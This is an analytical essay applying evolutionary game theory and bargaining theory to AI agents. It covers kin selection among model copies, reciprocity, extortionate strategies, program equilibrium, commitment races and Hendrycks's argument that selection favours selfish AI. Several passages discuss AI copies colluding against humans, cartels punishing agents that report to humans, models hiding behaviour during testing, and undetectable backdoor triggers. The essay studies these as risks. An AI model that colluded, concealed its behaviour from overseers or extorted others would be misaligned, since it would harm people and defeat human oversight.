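| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | Group size less than twice the number of groups | Competition between firms or fleets |

In kin selection, *r* is the chance that two relatives share a gene, which is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. AI agents have no genes, but *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the rule's most general form also covers agents that find each other by other means, such as a visible label. Copies of one model can therefore count as kin if they interact with each other more often than they would by chance.

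Suppose an agent has 40% of its dealings with its own copies and the rest with random members of the population, and that help is worth three times as much to the recipient as the helper gives up. For every unit the agent gives up, its copies gain 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average, so a line of agents that helps everyone outgrows one that helps nobody. But if copies can recognise each other, a line that helps only its own copies does better still, because it gives up nothing to help strangers. Kin selection then favours helping only one's own copies, which benefits a hostile model's copies as much as a pro-social model's.

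Direct reciprocity, the mechanism behind tit for tat, needs agents that meet again and recognise each other. An AI agent can easily abandon an account and open a new one. If there is a 90% chance of another round, but only a 50% chance that the partners will still recognise each other in that round, the effective value of *w* is 0.45, not far above the minimum of a third.

Indirect reciprocity works between strangers because agents help those with a good reputation. Here *q* is the chance that an agent knows its partner's reputation. A public record could supply this knowledge, but one that listed only who had refused whom would penalise an AI agent for shunning a known fraudster. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, modelled selection among social norms and found that a simple one emerged, in which an agent earns a good reputation by helping good agents or refusing to help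 bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite.

Reputation can also undermine the cooperation it supports. In the simulations of *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization*, most agents in cooperative periods respond to how others have treated their friends. A second type, named after the psychologist Fritz Heider, keeps its likes and dislikes consistent with those of its friends. This type eventually takes over and splits the population into hostile camps, which allows defectors to invade.

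Network reciprocity needs no memory. If agents deal only with a few fixed neighbours, cooperators can form clusters and help each other. But a cooperator has to help every neighbour, so the benefit-to-cost ratio of helping must exceed the average number of neighbours, *k*. Network reciprocity therefore gives little protection to an agent that can contact thousands of others over the internet, unless somebody restricts its contacts.

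The evidence from people is mixed too. According to *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2019), experiments seem to confirm the rule but not its assumption that agents imitate neighbours who do better. That assumption may suit AI systems better than people, since companies copy successful products.

In Nowak's model of group selection, defectors do better than cooperators within each mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. When a group splits, another dies out. Cooperators are favoured when the benefit of helping is more than 1 + *n*/*m* times its cost, where *n* is the maximum size of a group and *m* is the number of groups, so many small groups suit them best. With a hundred groups of at most 20 agents, the benefit must be more than 1.2 times the cost. With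 ten companies running a thousand agents each, it must be more than 101 times the cost.

Movement between groups makes this harder. If each group accepts an average of two outsiders during its lifetime, the required ratio of benefit to cost rises by 2, and a benefit of three times the cost is no longer enough. Firms that license or copy each other's models would have the same effect. Even where group selection favors cooperation, members help only their own group, as in Hinton's tribal example.

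### How many cooperators it takes

In the earlier example, where *w* was 0.9, tit for tat had to make up 5.6% of the population before it could spread. Nowak's general payoffs give the threshold for any *w*. Two tit-for-tat players each expect a payoff of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, it gets −*c* and the defector gets *b*. Two defectors get nothing.

If a share *x* of the population plays tit for tat and the rest always defect, their average payoffs are

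tit for tat: *x*(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) − (1 − *x*)*c*

defectors: *xb*

Setting the two equal and collecting the terms in *x* gives

*xw*(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) = *c*,

so the threshold share is

*x* = *c*(1 − *w*)/(*w*(*b* − *c*)).

The table shows the threshold for *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

| Chance of another round, *w* | Average number of rounds | Share of tit for tat needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 100% |
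| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |

Short relationships are therefore a serious obstacle. If agents keep losing track of each other's identities, so that *w* falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the threshold rises from 5.6% to 61%. Simulations with a wider range of strategies give similar results. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* found that its main results held if agents interacted for at least ten rounds, and that cooperation was unlikely to evolve in shorter relationships. Many AI agents fall well short of ten rounds because they work for a client only once.

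Three rows of the table correspond to three degrees of success that Nowak distinguishes. Tit for tat can resist rare defectors when *w* is above a third, and it wins from more than half of all possible starting mixes when *w* is above a half. When *w* is above 0.6, a single tit-for-tat player in a large population of defectors is more likely to take over than a newcomer whose strategy makes no difference to its payoff. This last result holds for the Moran process when payoffs only slightly affect which agents spread.

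The threshold assumes that agents meet at random, and it disappears if even a few newcomers seek each other out. With *w* = 0.9, a newcomer whose own kind make up a fraction *r* of its relationships earns 20*r* − (1 − *r*) on average among defectors, who earn almost nothing. This is positive once *r* exceeds 1/21, or just under 5%. A developer could arrange that by launching a group of agents that trade with each other before they trade with anyone else.

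### Errors, drift and the return of defectors

These calculations assume that agents never make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting, so each averages 1 per round instead of 2. Another accident may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In a very long relationship, the players spend equal time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, so even very rare accidents cut their average payoff from 2 to 1.

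Theorists proposed two other strategies to address this weakness. One, generous tit for tat, rewards cooperation as tit for tat does but forgives a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two thirds in the example. A permanent defector then receives help in two thirds of the rounds and earns 3 × 2/3 = 2 per round, the same as cooperators earn from each other. If the strategy forgave more often, the defector would earn more than the cooperators.

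A player using the other strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Suppose one of two such players defects by accident. The victim earns −1 and switches to defection, while the culprit earns 3 and keeps defecting. Both earn 0 in the next round, so they return to cooperation two rounds after the accident.

Nowak considers win-stay, lose-shift better than tit for tat at maintaining cooperation, but it is worse at establishing it. Against a permanent defector, it cooperates every second round and loses an average of 0.5 per round. In very long relationships, it must make up half the population before it can spread, whereas tit for tat needs only a tiny share. If win-stay, lose-shift accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 3 and so keeps defecting. A population of agents using this strategy could therefore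 be highly cooperative and still be dangerous for humans who cannot retaliate.

That readiness to exploit stops unconditional cooperators from spreading. Tit for tat has no such protection. Without errors, unconditional cooperators can spread among tit-for-tat players only by chance, but errors let them earn more than tit for tat because they never start a cycle of retaliation, so selection increases their number. When *w* is 0.9 and errors are rare, defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators make up about 63% of the population. A defector then earns 30 from each unconditional cooperator and 3 from each tit-for-tat player, for an average of about 20, the same as cooperators earn.

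Defectors now multiply until they have few unconditional cooperators left to exploit. If tit for tat still makes up more than 5.6% of the population, it can recover, and the cycle begins again. Nowak notes that cycles among defectors, tit for tat and unconditional cooperators are common in such models. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* argues more generally that if new strategies can keep appearing, some sequence of them will eventually undermine any equilibrium.

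In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) evolved strategies made up of probabilities for responding to earlier moves. Populations settled on cooperation or defection depending on the mutation rate, how quickly new agents replaced old ones, and how much agents remembered. All of these affect how well an agent can predict its opponent. Unpredictability might be a problem for AI systems, since developers replace models every few months and a new version may treat old partners differently.

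The results also depend on which strategies take part. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, entered 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that performed well in every kind of environment. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes principles for choosing a model's strategies, starting with an unbiased set of equally complex ones. A model that includes tit for tat but leaves out clever ways of exploiting it will make cooperation look safer than it is.

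Cooperators can thus make up most of a population most of the time but always remain vulnerable to defectors. This is not very reassuring if the first betrayal does permanent damage.

### Extortion and generosity

In 2012, the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that never score less than their partner, whereas tit for tat never scores more. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that a player that looks only at the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between both players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* defines the extortionate kind as those that make a player's long-term payoff rise χ times as much as its partner's, where the player chooses χ.

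With χ = 2 and the usual payoffs, one suitable strategy cooperates 80% of the time after mutual cooperation, 50% after exploiting its partner, 30% after being exploited, and never after mutual defection. Against an unconditional cooperator, it earns about 2.29 per round and its victim about 1.14. The victim can punish it by defecting more often, but that also lowers the victim's own payoff, so a partner that cares only about its own score will keep cooperating.

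There are also generous zero-determinant strategies, which accept the larger share of any loss when the pair earn less than they would from constant cooperation. One of them loses twice as much as its partner. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, 70% of the time after exploiting its partner, 50% after being exploited and 20% after mutual defection. The table shows what the row player earns per round against the column player in a very long game.

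| | Generous | Extortionate |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 2 | 0.67 |
| Extortionate | 1.33 | 0 |

The extortioner beats the generous player by 1.33 to 0.67 in a direct contest. But in a large population of generous players, a lone extortioner earns 1.33 while the others earn 2 from each other. In a population of extortioners, a lone generous player earns 0.67 while the extortioners earn nothing from each other. The generous strategy therefore spreads from any starting share.

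Two papers from 2013 found the same pattern across many strategies. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin showed that evolution in large populations leads from extortion to generosity. Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that extortioners can help cooperation get started among defectors but don't last once cooperation is established. But extortioners persisted in very small populations. In the example, a lone extortioner outscores a single generous rival, ties with two and falls behind three or more. If only two or three AI companies compete for a market, beating the nearest rival may matter more than doing well on average.

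Hilbe and colleagues also found that extortion does well when two separate populations evolve against each other. It benefits the population that evolves more slowly, because the faster one keeps adapting to the extortioner's terms. This suggests that the AI systems that adapt fastest won't always have the upper hand.

Recognition would help extortioners too. According to *The Art of War*, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations, but can be effective if players identify their opponents and adjust to them. If the extortioners in the example recognised and cooperated with each other, they would earn 2 from each other instead of 0, and would take over once they made up more than a third of the population. Copies of one AI model might be able to recognise and cooperate with each other in this way.

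Extortion can also work on people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which human subjects played against computers. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one. More than half of the extortionate players earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The subjects learned to cooperate about as often with extortionate players as with generous ones, perhaps because they saw no point in punishing a machine to change its behavior.

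*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that players who receive a bonus for outscoring their partners continue to extort them even when the partners resist. A company that judges its AI agents by how often they beat their counterparts in negotiations creates such a bonus.

How strategies spread can matter as much as their payoffs. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed players on networks and compared two ways of changing strategy. When players imitated a neighbour, both extortion and unconditional cooperation died out. When players instead switched to a strategy that would give them a higher payoff against their current neighbours, both could coexist with defection, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. This happened if the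 temptation to defect was large or some players had many more contacts than others.

### Who pays for punishment

Tit for tat punishes defectors by withholding help. Agents can also pay to fine them. Suppose ten agents can each pay 1 into a project that triples the money and shares it equally among them. A contributor gets back only 0.3 from its own payment, so it gains 0.7 by not contributing. If each punisher pays 0.1 to fine a defector 0.2, four punishers are enough to make defection unprofitable, since their fines total 0.8.

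But a second-order free rider, an agent that contributes to the project and leaves the punishing to others, saves 0.1 every time someone defects. If such agents replace all but three of the punishers, the fine drops to 0.6 and defecting again yields more than contributing. The loss of punishers can go unnoticed for a long time, since punishers and free riders behave identically while nobody defects.

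Nowak does not count punishment as a sixth mechanism, because something else must keep the punishers from disappearing. Punishment can increase cooperation, but every evolutionary model of it he knew of relied on another mechanism, such as reputation, group selection or a limited network.

One solution is for agents to pay into an enforcement fund in advance, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. This pooled punishment costs money even if nobody defects, but second-order free riders, who don't pay for enforcement, can be identified and punished before anyone defects. In 2010, Karl Sigmund and colleagues found that agents who punish individually do better than those who pay into a pool if second-order free riders go unpunished. If these free riders are punished too, pooled punishment prevails, and it is more stable though less efficient.

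In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that agents can stabilise almost any behaviour, even one that benefits nobody, if they punish both those who fail to conform and those who fail to punish. This works as long as disobeying leaves an agent worse off than obeying. AI agents could use such a system to stop fraud, but they could equally use it to punish any agent that reported a cartel to humans.

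People sometimes punish cooperators. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported this in 2008 after running public-goods experiments with students in 16 cities. In several cities, participants spent a good deal on punishing people who had contributed more than they had. Where this was common, allowing punishment increased cooperation little or not at all. Enforcement therefore favours pro-social AI only if most of the agents with the power to punish are pro-social, or if someone else can hold the punishers to account.

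### Does natural selection favour selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, drew a much bleaker conclusion from evolutionary theory in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may come to dominate AI development, in which case the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, he argued, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

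He bases the argument on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems can meet these conditions without reproducing like animals, because they already differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new models from old ones, and users adopt some models more widely than others.

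In Hendrycks's main example, one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI may rarely break the law, but it can do so whenever that is profitable, so it should earn more. This advantage shrinks if customers can tell the two AIs apart and refuse to deal with the second. Indirect reciprocity protects cooperators in the same way.

He uses "selfish" broadly, which makes his claim easier to defend but less informative. He means behaviour that spreads an agent's information, whether or not the agent intends harm, and he often includes AIs that help each other but not humans. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even counts AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. An AI that puts people out of work simply by being useful can be selfish in this sense without being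 antisocial. Selection favours traits that help an agent spread almost by definition, so what matters is whether those traits harm people.

Hendrycks accepts that several of the mechanisms in Nowak's rules may produce cooperation among AIs, but expects them to exclude humans. Reciprocity requires each side to have something to offer. An AI that gives up 1 unit each time it helps a person gains from a long relationship if the person's help is worth 3 units, but loses if that help is worth only 0.5, however often they repeat the exchange. Kin selection favours similar AIs, and group selection favours humans only if groups that include them outperform groups of AIs alone.

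This is a strong argument about AIs that no longer need people, but it is weaker while people still own the data centres and decide which systems to copy. In an evolutionary model, being copied is the most important benefit, so people have a lot to offer. However, they can reward only the behaviour they see. Hendrycks compares the problem to Volkswagen's cars, which were built to pass emissions tests and polluted more on the road. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's point that punishment has made aggressive people careful without removing aggression from humanity. Enforcement can therefore limit harm even if it doesn't increase the share of pro-social agents.

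Much depends on whether selection acts on unguided variation. In an appendix, Hendrycks states Lewontin's conditions more precisely, requiring variation to pass to the next generation "without developmental bias". Retraining is such a bias, since developers deliberately change a model before releasing its successor. The three conditions may still hold well enough for selection to operate, but they no longer determine the direction in which AI systems change.

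Suppose AI systems exploit people in 10% of cases where they could profit from it. The worst offenders earn more and get copied more, which would raise the average to 12% in the next generation. If developers retrain every model to exploit people a fifth less often, the average falls to 9.6%. But if models hide some of their behaviour during testing and retraining reduces exploitation by only a tenth, the average rises to 10.8%. Selection is equally strong in both cases, so the difference comes from how much exploitation developers can detect and correct.

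Hendrycks's claim that selection will overwhelm human intentions therefore holds only if harmful traits keep appearing and surviving despite developers' efforts. His prediction that people will lose control as AIs go through generations in minutes depends on the same condition, since it assumes that nobody checks the changes. Variation need not be completely random for these claims to hold, but it must escape effective guidance.

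Hendrycks's argument about competition between companies has no such requirement. A firm may deliberately choose an AI with weak scruples because it fears losing to a rival that does the same. Hendrycks regards this as natural selection too, since competition limits the firm's choices. Whether or not that label fits, retraining may then make models more ruthless instead of less. The distinction between guided and unguided variation weakens this part of his case least.

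His argument for what he calls fitness convergence doesn't need random variation either. AIs that can edit their own values might decide to value only their own propagation, and outcompete those that still care about anything else. They would resemble Carlsmith's locusts, although Carlsmith's argument does not depend on how locusts arise. But convergence requires fierce and lasting competition. An AI with a secure supply of computing power could keep values that give it no competitive advantage.

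Hendrycks thinks that cooperating AIs may be the best defence against selfish ones. He proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and humans that would stop any single system from seizing control, much as groups of early humans restrained bullies. It would work only while no system was stronger than all the others combined, and its members would have to spend resources on enforcement even when nobody was misbehaving. Humans would also need to keep some control over it. Hendrycks warns that the AIs might otherwise collude against people, and that if designers tried to prevent this by making the AIs artificially dependent on humans, evolutionary pressure would work against that dependence.

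## Commitment, threats and bargains between opposed agents

Unlike the agents in evolutionary models, AI systems with opposed values could negotiate. They could trade, divide resources or threaten each other. The results would depend on credible commitments, which are promises or threats that others have reason to believe an agent will carry out.

### What makes a promise or threat credible

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim promises silence but will have no reason to keep the promise once free. The kidnapper may therefore see no safe option except murder, even though both want the release. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each had something to hold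 over the other.

Threats raise the same problem, and commitment helps both extortioners and those who resist them. Suppose an antisocial AI demands 30 units of resources from a pro-social one and threatens to destroy 50 if it refuses. Attacking would use up 5 of the antisocial AI's own units. If the target refuses, an attack would gain the antisocial AI nothing, so it will probably back down if it can still change its mind. If it has irrevocably bound itself to attack, the target does better to hand over 30 units than to lose 50. But if the target has already bound itself to refuse, and the attacker knows this, the attacker gains nothing by making the threat and loses 5 units if it carries it out.

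People bind themselves through contracts, deposits and reputations, which take time or depend on outsiders. AI systems might have more direct methods. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AIs, gives the example of an AI that hands a decision to a subagent with fixed instructions that others can audit. An AI could also let a negotiating partner test a copy of it in thousands of situations. A developer might also prove which data and training methods produced a model, so that others could check that it wasn't secretly trained to break promises. Nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably for the largest models.

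### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that acts for it and can read the other players' programs. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

In the donation game, where a player can give up 1 point to give the other player 3, two such programs earn 2 points each. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the first player earns at most 0, so neither can gain by changing its program alone. This is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. In it, selfish strangers cooperate even though they meet only once.

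The same method can enforce much less attractive deals. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, which is the most a player can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the donation game, that is 0. Suppose two programs require one player to help every time and the other to help only 40% of the time. The first player earns 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 on average, and the second earns 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. The exploited player has no reason to switch programs, since it would then earn at most 0.

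Programs that cooperate only with exact copies are also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code would make the other defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls such a program CliqueBot and compares a population of them to a war between incompatible cliques. Under this rule, pro-social AIs from two developers would defect against each other, while copies of a single hostile model would cooperate.

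A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on without end. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem with FairBot, an agent that cooperates if it can prove the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also be used to reason about computer programs.

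Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, which isn't obvious, since each cooperates only if the other does. His proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for a statement P, then it can prove P itself.

Here P is "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, and so it cooperates too. The formal system can establish this by inspecting their code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. The reasoning behind the theorem, applied to this case, goes as follows:

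1. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, both FairBots cooperate." Logicians know how to write such self-referring sentences in arithmetic.
2. Suppose that S is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that S is provable.
3. From S and the fact that S is provable, the system can prove that both FairBots cooperate.
4. Each FairBot then finds the proof it is looking for, so both cooperate.
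5. Steps 2 to 4 have established that if S is provable, both FairBots cooperate. This is what S states, so these steps amount to a proof of S.
6. Since S is provable, both FairBots cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that the argument supposes a proof of the FairBots' cooperation exists and works out what the programs would then do, without assuming that they actually cooperate. The argument also requires the formal system to be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. The two FairBots needn't have identical code, and Barasz and colleagues found that they can use different programming languages or even different formal systems.

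A small change in the rule can reverse the result. Suppose two agents each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect. By the same theorem, each finds a proof that the other will defect, so both defect, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if it never cooperates with an agent that defects against it. FairBot has this property, but it also cooperates with agents that would cooperate with anyone. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, with slightly stronger axioms, that the other agent would defect against an unconditional defector. The table shows the row agent's payoff in the donation game.

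| | Always cooperate | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When FairBot meets a defector, both earn 0, so FairBot neither beats the defector nor takes anything it already had. But in a population of only these two types, FairBot spreads from any starting share, because it earns 2 when it meets another FairBot, while defectors earn nothing. Tit for tat needed a starting share of 5.6% in the earlier example because it loses a point to each defector it meets.

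Like tit for tat, FairBot can still lose population share to unconditional cooperators by chance, and defectors can invade once those cooperators exceed two thirds of the population. PrudentBot prevents this by exploiting unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues defend this exploitation with a deliberately silly example, in which a cold virus "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse, and people feel no obligation to cooperate in return. But a person who helps an AI without being able to read its code may also look like an unconditional cooperator, and PrudentBot would then be antisocial towards that person.

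### When code is hard to read or easy to fake

Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is artificial, since it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and may require impossibly long computations. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends Löb's theorem to agents that can search only for proofs of limited length, so two such agents can still cooperate if they have enough computing power. An agent with too little computing power will defect against some partners that would have cooperated, because it cannot find the proof.

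A dishonest agent could also show FairBot's code to others while running something else. To prevent this, the others would need a way to check which program the agent's hardware is running and to make sure that program isn't replaced later. Even then, the agent might have other programs elsewhere that don't follow the deal.

A more basic difficulty is that a neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, with no readable line that tells it to keep its promises. FairBot probably couldn't prove that a neural network will cooperate, so it would defect even if the network were pro-social. Testing a model isn't enough either. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a hidden trigger that no efficient test of the model's behaviour will find.

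Simulation is less demanding than proof. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a kind of one-shot tit for tat, a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does what the other program does against it. If the probability is 5%, two such programs simulate each other about 20 times on average before one cooperates without running another simulation. Each earlier simulation then copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates 5% of the time and loses an average of 0.05 units.

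Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation-based programs treat two opponents alike if they behave alike, so an irrelevant comment in an opponent's code does no damage. Such programs could in principle be used with neural networks too, and researchers have since experimented with language models that can read each other's code. But a simulated AI must not be able to tell that it is in a simulation, or it could cooperate there and defect in the real encounter.

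### Commitment races

An antisocial AI could use these methods to make its threats credible, and a pro-social one could use them to make its refusals credible. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could lead each to commit itself before it has thought things through. His concern is with consequentialists, agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions and not how they came to face those choices. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation.

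His simplest example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other now has to swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same time, they crash.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each build a successor locked into demanding 60% of a resource. Suppose there are 100 units and that AIs which haven't locked in a demand split them equally. If only one AI has locked in, the other accepts 40, and if both have, a conflict leaves each with nothing. Locking in then yields more on average whenever the chance that the other has done so is below 20%. If each puts the chance at 10% and can't check in time, both lock in and get nothing.

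It seems each AI could lock in the 60% demand with a clause that withdraws it if the other has made an incompatible demand. But according to the agenda, each may prefer to leave the clause out, because an AI that expects the other to withdraw its demand can exploit the clause by locking in a high demand of its own.

Kokotajlo argues that an agent gives in only to commitments it has already learned about, so an agent that commits before studying its opponent can gain an advantage from its ignorance. Moving first therefore depends on what an agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. Faster thinking doesn't solve the problem, because an AI that can predict others very well may discover their commitments before it has made its own.

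Even agents that only want to resist bullying may end up at war. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

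Suppose two AIs divide a resource. One values its share in proportion to its size, while the other has diminishing returns and values a share *s* at √*s*. The Nash solution gives the AI with diminishing returns a third of the resource, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 38%. If each AI defines a fair split by the solution that favours it, they disagree about only 5% of the resource, but each is committed to punishing the other for bullying.

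Kokotajlo considers the objection that people rarely make devastating threats, so AIs might not either. He replies that an AI could commit itself far more firmly than a person by altering its own code, and might be harder to retaliate against. He also notes that people do make such threats where no authority restrains them. But he isn't certain the problem is serious, and he agrees that AIs also have a reason to think before committing.

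*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed solving commitment races by having AIs avoid simulating each other until they had made their own commitments. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, and now claims only that the approach would keep slightly incompatible commitments from leading to disaster.

### The cost of refusing threats

A pro-social AI could adopt a policy of never giving in to extortion. In the earlier example, the attacker gains 30 units if the target pays and loses 5 if it doesn't, so a threat is worthwhile if the chance of payment is above about 14%. A reputation for refusing therefore deters this attacker only if it makes the attacker at least about 86% sure that the target won't pay.

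Refusing also harms the target, which loses 50 each time an attacker carries out its threat, compared with 30 each time it gives in. A policy of refusing therefore benefits the target only if it reduces the number of threats by more than 40%. It will not deter attackers that don't know about it, don't believe in it or committed themselves earlier.

These losses may fall on people who had no say in the policy. A pro-social AI's concern for people gives an extortioner more targets, because a hostile AI can threaten the hospitals or power stations they depend on. The same threat wouldn't work against an opponent that is indifferent to people, and the pro-social AI wouldn't want to harm them anyway.

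Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a softer policy in which an agent accepts unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose an opponent demands 60 units out of 100 and the agent considers 50 fair. If the agent accepts with a probability just below five sixths, the opponent expects slightly less than 50 and gains nothing by asking for 60. Conflict occurs about 17% of the time instead of every time. The risk of conflict is much smaller if the two agents have nearly the same idea of fairness.

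### Making conflict less destructive

Opposed AIs could also agree to limit the damage if a threat fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) studies players who send representatives to play a game for them. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the representatives would have played the original game.

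Suppose two AIs send delegates to negotiate, and if talks fail, they go to war and each side loses 50 units. The AIs could restrict their delegates to a limited kind of conflict in which each side loses only 10, but instruct them to bargain as if each would lose 50. If delegates play games with the same structure in the same way, they will make the same demands as they would under the threat of war, and talks will fail just as often. With a 4% chance of failure, each side's expected loss falls from 2 units to 0.4. The AIs can make this arrangement without agreeing on a fair split or predicting how the talks will go.

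A surrogate goal can divert threats toward something worthless. Before anyone threatens it, a pro-social AI could build a successor that cares slightly more about some worthless file than about a hospital's power supply. An extortioner would then threaten the file, if this was just as effective and no harder. If the successor refused and the extortioner carried out the threat, the file would be lost but the hospital would keep its power. The extortioner would still gain whenever the successor gave in, so a surrogate goal limits the harm from threats but does not prevent extortion.

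Two AIs could also agree to fight a simulated war and honour the result. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several reasons why AIs might not reach such agreements. An AI might demand more because it expects failed talks to do little harm, much as an insured driver may take more risks. Each side might insist on a different safe improvement, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. Developers might also accidentally rule out surrogate goals, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval and making no exception for a war that had killed all the humans.

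Most of these arrangements depend on promises that the other side can verify in advance. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) examines promises that others can check by watching what happens, such as disarmament, where a player gives up certain actions. An observer can see that an agent has used a forbidden weapon without reading its code. But detection comes after the weapon has been used, and it helps only if the violator still has something to lose.

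An outsider might also be able to improve the outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, consider a principal who chooses a game for a group of agents without knowing which equilibrium they will reach. A company is in a similar position when it writes the rules of a marketplace for AI agents.

### Why opposed AIs would fight at all

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational opponents should prefer a peaceful deal that reflects what each could expect from fighting. Baliga and Sjostrom argue that the balance of power can't explain a war by itself, because an explanation must also show why the parties didn't settle. The standard model comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

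Suppose one AI has a 70% chance of winning a war against another, the winner takes everything, and the war does each side damage worth a tenth of what is at stake. The stronger AI can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the stakes from war and the weaker one 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any split that gives the stronger AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore better for both than fighting.

This only partly helps a pro-social AI. A hostile AI that would probably win a war can get most of the prize without fighting. A side that cares about the victims also loses more in a war. If the weaker AI is pro-social and counting human deaths raises its cost of war from 0.1 to 0.3, it expects to gain nothing from fighting. The range then extends from 0.6 to 1, and the hostile AI can demand almost everything. If the pro-social AI is the stronger one, it may have to settle for as little as 0.4 because of its higher costs.

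Private information can prevent a deal. If the stronger AI believes it has an 80% chance of winning, it will insist on a share of at least 0.7. If the weaker one believes its opponent's chance is only 50%, it will concede at most 0.6. No split satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 0.3 and the combined losses from war are only 0.2.

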